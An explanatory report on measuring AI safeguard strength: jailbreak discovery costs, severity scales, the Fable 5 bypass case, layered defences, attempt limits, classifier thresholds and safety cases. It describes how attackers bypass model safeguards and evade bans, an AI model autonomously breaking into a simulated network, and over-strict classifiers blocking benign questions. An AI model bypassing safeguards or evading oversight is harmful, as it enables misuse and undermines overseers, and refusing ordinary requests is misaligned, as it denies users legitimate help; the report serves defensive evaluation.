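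Cunningham and colleagues report that participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version, and that the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. They estimated the total by dividing the system's logs into five-minute periods to measure how long people were active. The total includes participants who found nothing, but leaves out time spent thinking or preparing away from the system. The 30 hours cover only the successful attack. Someone as skilled as the average participant should expect to need closer to 1,736 hours than 30. At $50 an hour, 1,736 hours would cost $86,800, and 30 hours would cost $1,500.

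The rule of three also applies to hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, so similar participants working under the same rules would probably find fewer than one every 580 hours. Other people might do much better. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, times how long its own experts take to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find in the newer one. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The increase applies only to certain models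 and kinds of request, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

AISI's timings measure how long a specialist needs to break one model. They don't include the years the specialist spent learning the work, and they may not include the time spent building tools. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. It also reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

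Those six hours and Anthropic's 1,736 measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT was almost 300 times easier to break. AISI timed one expert team on a successful attack, while Anthropic added up the time of everyone who tried. The teams also wanted different things from the models and had to meet different standards of success.

### Searches run by AI

Labour is often the largest part of an attack's cost, and AI can replace some of it. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and 5,000 queries at 2 cents each, for a total of $4,100. If an AI agent does 90% of the skilled work for $200 in computing, the total falls to $700.

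Defenders can't make the attacker's agent more expensive, but they can make queries more expensive. This is now more useful because queries account for 14% of the attack's cost in the example, up from 2% originally. If the defender closes an account after every 50 queries and each new account costs the attacker $20, the search needs 100 accounts, which adds $2,000 unless the attacker can search on a substitute model or a bought copy.

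AISI recently measured the cost of AI labour for a different task, breaking into a company's computer network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure a simulated network for the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it the first time AISI used it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

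The network had no human defenders, and AISI tested the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks. An outsider would have to get past those safeguards first, so the intrusion would also include the cost of a jailbreak. The test also didn't try to evade a trained classifier. It is therefore good evidence that AI can do long, skilled attack work cheaply, but only indirect evidence about the cost of finding jailbreaks.

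Defenders can also run cheap searches before release. At FAR.AI's average price, Grok's developer could have found 63 universal jailbreaks for about $3,650 in computing charges, plus the cost of the toolkit. The developer would have to fix all 63, because an attacker needs only one, and still keep harmless requests working. But the developer can search without limits on accounts or queries, and can fix many similar jailbreaks at once by retraining a classifier on them.

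An estimate of attack cost should state which tools the attacker has and the date of the estimate. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's network, so a test with that model would have given no cost for a successful attack. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. Engadget reports that after AISI's result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier out of date.

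## How serious is a bypass once it is found?

A defender can use the cost of a bypass to estimate how many people could afford it, but neither the cost nor the success rate shows how much harm they could do with it. Suppose two jailbreaks each work on 90% of requests. The first gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a common lock, which anyone can learn from a video, so blocking it prevents almost no harm. The second gets the chatbot to find flaws in banking software that no other tool can find.

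The severity of a bypass is the harm that attackers can do with it beyond what they could do without it. If criminals would cause $10 million of damage a year with a jailbreak and $9.9 million with only their other tools, the jailbreak accounts for $100,000 of damage a year.

FAR.AI found that Gemini was cheap to jailbreak. In response, Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said in WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. That is true, but without an agreed way to measure severity, outsiders can't tell how far it excuses Gemini's result.

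### The Fable 5 restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the order applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

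A second letter on 26 June let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, instead attributed the discovery to officials. Mondaq, citing public reporting, describes a more serious bypass, which unlocked the model's unrestricted ability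 to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits. Anthropic's account is the most specific, and the company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but it had the most to gain from describing the bypass as minor.

The government's letter cited two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about products that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Neither includes a test for how serious a jailbreak must be. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the issue narrow on 12 June and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on lifting the controls,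 which says that his department worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 but does not rate the jailbreak's severity.

Anthropic's defence rested on a comparison with other models. It reports that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also found these vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker gained nothing from those particular answers. But the same prompting method might still have led Fable 5 to other vulnerabilities that weaker models would miss. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the other models searched from scratch or had a hint about where to look, which would have made the task much easier.

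Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during routine coding. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That doesn't settle how severe the bypass was, since a safeguard can be very hard to get past and still let through one dangerous answer.

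### Anthropic's draft scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
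- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

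The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. But if capability gain is 0, the rater stops and assigns CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works on everything.

Raters may use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others, or if a narrow technique has exposed an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software. In the last case, the technique's low score for breadth would otherwise make the level too low for a result that could harm thousands of companies.

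The capability gain was zero or close to it according to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, but high according to the account in Mondaq. The scale would not have resolved this disagreement in June, but it would have given both sides a question they could test, namely what Fable 5 could find with this technique that other available models could not.

### The same answer at two dates

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging tool that very many programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell.

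Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. In those versions, the jailbreak gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so it gets a higher level. In a third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, scoring stops, and the level is CJS-0.

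An attacker who finds a server that is still vulnerable to Log4Shell can do as much damage as in 2021. But the attacker could find the flaw with an ordinary scanner, so blocking the jailbreak would not protect the server.

The example also shows that, although raters may not use their own judgement to lower a level, a new calculation against today's tools can still take any jailbreak down to zero. A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison.

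### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum's draft from November 2026, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, uses nearly the same four axes. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The final rating, from low to critical, combines the two. Tom's Hardware describes what the lowest and highest scores mean:

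| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
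| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

For example, an attacker might jailbreak a model to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Black-market services already sell such attacks, so the capability gain is 0 unless the jailbreak produces a better attack than those on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still do harm, and that the developer should handle it through ordinary policies.

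The two systems can still rate the same jailbreak differently. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak after an afternoon's work and reports it only to the developer. Anthropic's draft gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The Forum gives a 0 only to techniques that are hard to find, so this jailbreak wouldn't qualify. The Forum's approach is safer here, because someone else could find the jailbreak the same way even if the researcher keeps it confidential.

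### Comparison with CVSS

Both systems borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, such as whether they need a password, with how badly an attack would affect the system's data and operation. It doesn't account for what else the attacker could do.

CVSS rates the severity of a flaw, while Anthropic's scale rates how much help an attacker gets from the model. Log4Shell therefore has a CVSS base score of 10 no matter how many scanners detect it, but a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is at the bottom of Anthropic's scale.

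Experience with CVSS suggests that organisations will misuse any single score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix is no better than choosing at random. The base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. A newer score, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

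The jailbreak frameworks include likelihood, but base it on how easy a technique is to find and use. An equivalent of EPSS would need data on which known jailbreaks people go on to use, and most of that data is in developers' logs.

A jailbreak's rating under these frameworks also doesn't depend on where a company has installed the model. The same technique might make a customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing and make an agent with server access delete company records. Business Standard reports that Microsoft wants severity to depend on consequences such as unauthorised access, rather than on the technique alone. A developer can't know everywhere its customers use the model, so customers would have to do part of the rating.

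### Adding the scores

Scores such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 put jailbreaks in order, but the step from 0 to 1 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Adding scores from different axes treats all these steps as equal. Take two jailbreaks scored on the Forum's axes:

| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

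A plain sum ranks jailbreaks A and B equally, even though A makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards and B makes it only slightly better than existing tools.

Adding the points can be justified if each point multiplies the expected harm. Expected harm is roughly the harm per attack times the number of attacks, and multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If every point on every axis made the expected harm five times as large, A and B would be equally serious. But if a point of capability gain multiplied it by ten and a point on any other axis doubled it, A would have 10³ × 2³ = 8,000 times the expected harm of the least harmful possible jailbreak, and B would have 10 × 2⁵ = 320 times. A would then be 25 times as serious as B. Anthropic describes its levels as exponential but gives no measurements of how much a point on each axis increases the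 expected harm.

The same reasoning explains why zero capability gain needs its own rule. If a jailbreak adds no harm to any attack, it adds no harm in total, however many people use it. Zero has no logarithm, so no ordinary score for capability gain could make the sum low enough to represent zero harm. In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should also reduce the problem with A and B.

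Another approach is to publish the weights. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25·V + 0.15·M + 0.3·R + 0.3·F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and F the average quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80% quality, for a score of 6.95. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate. But the formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that worked perfectly everywhere would score 10 even if it produced only information available in a library.

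### Agreement between raters

A severity score is of little use if two competent people give the same jailbreak different levels. Anthropic's draft reports no test of whether raters agree. Business Standard says the Forum's framework will be tested on different jailbreaks, and several people could rate each one independently as part of that testing.

Such a test has to allow for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

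κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 80 of 100 jailbreaks "low" and 20 "high". If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 76, that is 8 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, so κ is only 0.25 despite the 76% agreement.

Raters could disagree about how to apply some of the definitions. Anthropic's draft gives full marks for discoverability to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The jailbreak from the afternoon's work fits both descriptions. Raters could also disagree about capability gain under the Forum's framework if a jailbreak removes all the safeguards from a weak model. They could score it 3 because the result is similar to a model without safeguards,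 or 0 because it is no better than existing tools.

### When several models have the same weakness

A moving baseline saves developers from urgently fixing jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new, but it can also underrate jailbreaks that are dangerous as a group. Suppose ten equally capable models can find a dangerous kind of flaw, and each has a jailbreak that unlocks this ability. Each developer can truthfully score its jailbreak at zero, because attackers could use any of the other nine models. Yet if all ten developers fixed their jailbreaks, attackers would lose the ability. The scores would reflect that benefit only if someone rated the ten jailbreaks together.

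Average severity could also fall from one year to the next because attackers have better tools elsewhere, even if no safeguard has improved.

### Who should do the rating?

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade reports about their own models, often with unpublished rubrics. A jailbreak that one developer considers extremely serious may hardly interest another. Developers also have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and writes that developers dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings.

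Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer who wants a low level can score capability gain low at the start. In the Fable 5 case, the published evidence on capability gain came from Anthropic's own tests of the other models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. They also want a third-party body to take over the grading eventually. To judge whether a jailbreak fully restores a model's abilities, that body's raters would have to test the model without safeguards, which developers rarely let outsiders do.

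An industry standard also has gaps because some developers are not in the Forum. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed six members in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include the developer of Grok, the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test.

### Beyond cyberattacks

Both frameworks cover only cyber misuse, and Anthropic's excludes fraud and most scams. Extending them to biological weapons would be difficult. A rater can measure capability gain in cybersecurity by giving several models the same program and counting the flaws they find. Nobody can safely compare how well people build a pathogen with and without a jailbreak, so raters would have to rely on written tests and expert opinion. Breadth may also need a different definition, because help with a single step could be very serious if it was the only step the attacker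 could not manage.

A score for a malware or fraud detector would need a different first axis. A criminal who evades a malware detector already has the malware, so the bypass lets them reach more victims rather than giving them a new ability. The axis would instead measure how much more the criminal can steal or damage than with the evasion methods already in use.

A company can measure the seriousness of a fraud bypass in dollars, which lets it add and compare losses without inventing a points system. Suppose criminals attempt 5,000 fraudulent payments a month, averaging $200 each, and the detector stops 90% of them. If a new bypass lowers that rate to 20%, the detector misses 4,000 payments instead of 500, and the extra loss is $700,000 a month. If an older trick had already lowered the rate to 25%, the new bypass adds only 250 missed payments, or $50,000 a month. A company that blocked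 the new bypass after three days would lose about a tenth of either amount. To make these estimates, the company needs to know how many criminals will adopt the bypass and what they were using before.

An anti-malware vendor would need to know which programs the bypass works for, how many customers' computers it exposes, and what an average infection costs. Those figures would give a reasonable estimate of the harm from the commodity criminal's ransomware. An estimate based on them would be far too low for a bypass that the patient specialist uses once, against one engineering firm, so the vendor would also have to report the largest loss a single customer could suffer.

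## How secure is the whole deployed system?

The harm from the commodity criminal's ransomware depends on the rest of the deployed system as well as the malware detector. A test of the detector alone can overstate the danger, because the customer's mail server may reject the message that carries the file, and a backup may let the customer restore the encrypted data. The test can also understate the danger if the product skips very large files to save time, because the criminal can then pad the ransomware so that the detector never scans it.

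Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack that bypassed a classifier. Many image recognition systems rescale a picture before classifying it, and researchers made pictures that showed something different once rescaled. The classifier correctly labelled the rescaled picture, but the system as a whole gave the wrong answer for the original.

The same model can also be used in different products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards, so a single jailbreak rate for their shared model would be wrong for at least one of them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that developers state whether safeguards are adequate for each major way they offer a model.

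### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a Meta employee, explain how Facebook fights spam. Someone who wants to post a spam image has to get past four layers of checks:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It stops people from sending many queries in a short time, which most black-box attacks require.
- The access layer checks whether an account obtained its permission to post legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake or compromised accounts.
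- The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users.
- The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech. The deep learning models that researchers usually attack belong here.

Facebook treats the content classifiers as its last line of defence. If the first three layers work well, most of the violations that reach the classifiers are small in scale and come from real users.

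The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, the activity layer can give that account a lower rate limit. A separate response layer then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait. Spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and may get different responses to the same post.

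Hiding which layer blocked a post can make an attack much slower. Suppose a spammer needs an account, a posting pattern and an image that each get past a different layer, and a random choice of each has a 10% chance of passing. If Facebook reveals only that a post failed, the spammer needs to try 1,000 combinations on average. If each failure revealed the layer responsible, the spammer could keep whatever had already passed and replace only the part that failed. That would take an average of 27 failures, nine for each layer, before the first success, or 28 attempts in total.

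Apruzzese and colleagues describe how the system works but give no detection rates for its layers, so readers cannot judge how well it works. They also warn that simple tricks can still defeat a complex system, as they did the phishing detector.

### Multiplying miss rates

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, together they miss 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. The general formula is

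P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

A tester who measures each layer separately learns only the first of these three factors. To measure the second factor, the tester has to run the attacks that got past the first layer through the second layer.

Even a small shared blind spot matters. Suppose all three layers always miss a certain kind of attack and err independently on all other attacks. In each row below, every layer still misses 10% of attacks when tested alone.

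| Share of attacks in the blind spot | Missed by all three layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

With a blind spot of just 1%, more than ten times as many attacks get through as the independent calculation predicts.

Layers that learned from similar data are likely to miss the same attacks. For example, a language model's refusal training, a prompt classifier and an answer classifier may all be weak in the same language. Facebook's layers examine different evidence, so they should make the same errors less often. But a spammer who takes over a real person's account may get past both the access layer and the activity layer because the account has years of normal activity.

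The calculation is unreliable against an adaptive attacker even if the layers' errors on past attacks were independent. The 0.1% figure is an average over attacks that nobody designed to beat all three layers. An attacker who finds an input that gets past the whole system may succeed every time by reusing it. The adaptive search therefore has to target all the layers together.

### A thousand attempts

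If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The system's owner can reduce the attacker's overall chance of success without improving the classifier by limiting the number of attempts.

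| Controls | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 63% |
| A ban after 50 attempts; the attacker can open four accounts | 200 | 18% |
| The same ban, with an identity check that holds the attacker to one account | 50 | 4.9% |
| A ban after 10 attempts, with the same identity check | 10 | 1.0% |

A rate limit slows an attacker down but doesn't cap the total number of attempts. At 20 attempts a day, an attacker needs 50 days to make 1,000, and in that time the defender may notice the attacker or retrain the classifier.

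These controls restrict each attacker, not attackers as a group. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, the chance that somebody succeeds is again 63%, and that person can publish the method. Identity checks also do little against an attacker with stolen accounts.

Like the estimates of attack cost, the 63% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If a detector always gives the same answer for the same file, sending that file 1,000 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

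Testing bans alongside other safeguards is awkward, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), written partly by AISI staff, proposes two tests. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the red team can't use. If a jailbreak takes ten hours to find and triggers six bans, and each new account takes five hours to get, the jailbreak counts as 40 hours of work.

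### Where to set the threshold

The owner can also make the classifier itself stricter, at the expense of legitimate users. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers are meant to block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include developing exploits, which security professionals do in authorised tests. Anthropic aims to block these too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
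- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. Any blocks here are probably false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests.

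Anthropic hasn't published the error rates for narrow and wide margins, but an invented example illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are hostile. With a narrow margin, a classifier misses 5% of the hostile requests and blocks 0.1% of the rest. With a wide margin, it misses 1% and blocks 2%. The wide margin stops four more hostile requests a day but blocks about 19,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 4,750 for each extra hostile request stopped. That would be absurd for ordinary spam, but it might be reasonable if one request in a few thousand could lead to an attack on a power grid.

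Fable 5 also makes each false alarm less disruptive. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system passes a request flagged as risky to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing to answer. A programmer still gets help, though of lower quality. An attacker may get help too, so a tester has to judge the weaker model's answer as well as whether the classifier flagged the request. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report.

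The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so they unlock requests that were probably harmless. It classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June this way, though that was its own judgement. A wide margin would not limit the harm from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock the dangerous requests as well.

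Users noticed the strictness at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" for launch.

The protein question triggered the biology safeguards, which blocked almost all biology queries when Anthropic launched them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and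 dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update also let more attacks through.

Anthropic plans to give verified biologists wider access. Different thresholds for different users should reduce the number of legitimate requests it blocks, but they make a verified account more valuable to steal. The tester has to assess each level of access separately.

### From test results to a decision

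A test can show that a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, but the developer still has to decide whether that is enough to release the product. Clymer and colleagues make this decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. They estimate the annual risk as

R = a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. An attempt is a project lasting more than two weeks by a novice with less than $30,000, not a single prompt. The average chance of success depends on how long people are willing to work and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Safeguards lower this chance by using up some of that time.

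Suppose 100 novices a year try to shut down a company's network, and each success does $10 million of damage. Half of them give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. Red-teamers find that getting past the AI assistant's safeguards takes two hours for every hour of useful help, so a novice with 12 weeks gets 4 weeks of help. A novice with 4 weeks gets too little help to do better than they would without the assistant.

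| | Chance of success in 4 weeks | Chance of success in 12 weeks | Successes a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55 | $5.5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 6% | 4 | $40 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 1.05 | $10.5 million |

The assistant with safeguards adds $5 million of expected damage a year. If the developer's limit is $6 million, it can release the product. But if there are really 200 attempts a year, the added damage is $10 million, and the same red-team result leads to the opposite decision. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but a developer should at least check which inputs would reverse its decision.

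The developer also has to plan for the safeguards to fail after release. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the added risk will climb towards $34.5 million a year, the level for an assistant without safeguards. The rise will be gradual because each attempt takes weeks. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that could respond within one month would act in time. They concede that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases open.

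A written record of the example might look like this:

| Part of the assessment | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protected asset | Company networks |
| Attacker models | Novices who work for 4 or 12 weeks; skilled groups need a separate assessment |
| Tested worst case | The red team's best adaptive attack on the complete product |
| Attack cost | Two hours of evasion for each hour of useful help |
| Severity | $10 million for each successful attack |
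| Response time | One month to fix the safeguards or restrict access |
| Residual risk | $5 million a year more than without the assistant, against a limit of $6 million |
| Triggers for retesting | A new model, tool, threshold or type of customer; a new attack method; a sudden change in the number of bans |

Clymer and colleagues would keep testing for as long as the product is in use, not only when one of these triggers occurs. Their red team would search social media for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker might.

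### What the published guidance asks for

AISI, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum have all published guidance on making such decisions, but each begins with a different question.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) describes five steps for developers. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The safety case from Clymer and colleagues is one way to carry out these steps.

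NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that starts from the harm misuse could cause and covers the additional risk a model creates. It stresses that attackers may also need equipment or ways to distribute a weapon, so controls on physical materials can matter more than the model's safeguards. It also sets out tasks for cloud providers, app stores and other organisations besides the developer. The January 2025 version is a second draft, and NIST took comments on it until 15 March.

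The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) describes how the Forum's members decide whether a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. The Forum advises them to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. The report does not recommend a particular set of safeguards or cover jailbreak prevention. A developer could therefore use it to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but would need another source for how to test whether they work.

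The clearest disagreement is over whether to estimate risk explicitly and compare it with a limit, as Clymer and colleagues want. The Forum agrees that such limits measure risk directly but considers them difficult to use reliably, and most of its members set limits on capabilities instead. A capability limit is easier to check, but the result is the same whether ten people or 10,000 are likely to misuse the model, so it can't replace an estimate of residual risk.

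Both approaches also focus on unskilled attackers. The Forum notes that its members' frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. A product could satisfy either approach even if no one had tested it against an attacker like the patient specialist.

None of the three bodies sets a pass mark that applies to every product. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 12 October 2026 post on the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need. AISI still planned to develop these practices with industry and others.

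### Who should test, and with what access

Developers know their systems best and can test them earliest, but they also gain from a favourable result. AISI therefore recommends that third parties gather the evidence or review the developer's evidence. NIST likewise wants outside evaluators to complement the developer's tests. Clymer and colleagues propose paying red-teamers well for successful attacks and excluding anyone with shares in the company.

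Outsiders can't do much without suitable access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Testing a complete product takes several kinds:

| Access | What the tester can find out |
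|---|---|
| An ordinary customer account, with all limits and bans active | How far an outsider gets before the system stops them |
| The product with bans switched off and classifier scores visible | How strong an attack a determined search can find |
| The model without safeguards | What an attacker would gain from a complete bypass |
| Logs and contact with the response team | Whether anyone notices an attack, and how quickly they act |

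A tester needs an ordinary account to measure the effect of bans, and also a special account that the system never bans, because they may lose the ordinary one before finding the strongest attack.

Anthropic used internal and external red-teamers before releasing Fable 5, according to Axios, and has since promised the US government early access to certain models and their safeguards. Public competitions bring in many more people, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes them as a unique way to assess AI systems under attack.

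GovAI's report criticizes current evaluations for mostly testing safeguards around the model and leaving out access controls and monitoring after release. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers test their monitoring and response with a drill before release. For example, a tester could use a new jailbreak from an ordinary account without warning the response team, then measure how long the team takes to notice and block it. If that takes six weeks, a safety case that assumes a one-month response is wrong, even if the red team correctly estimated the effort the attack requires.
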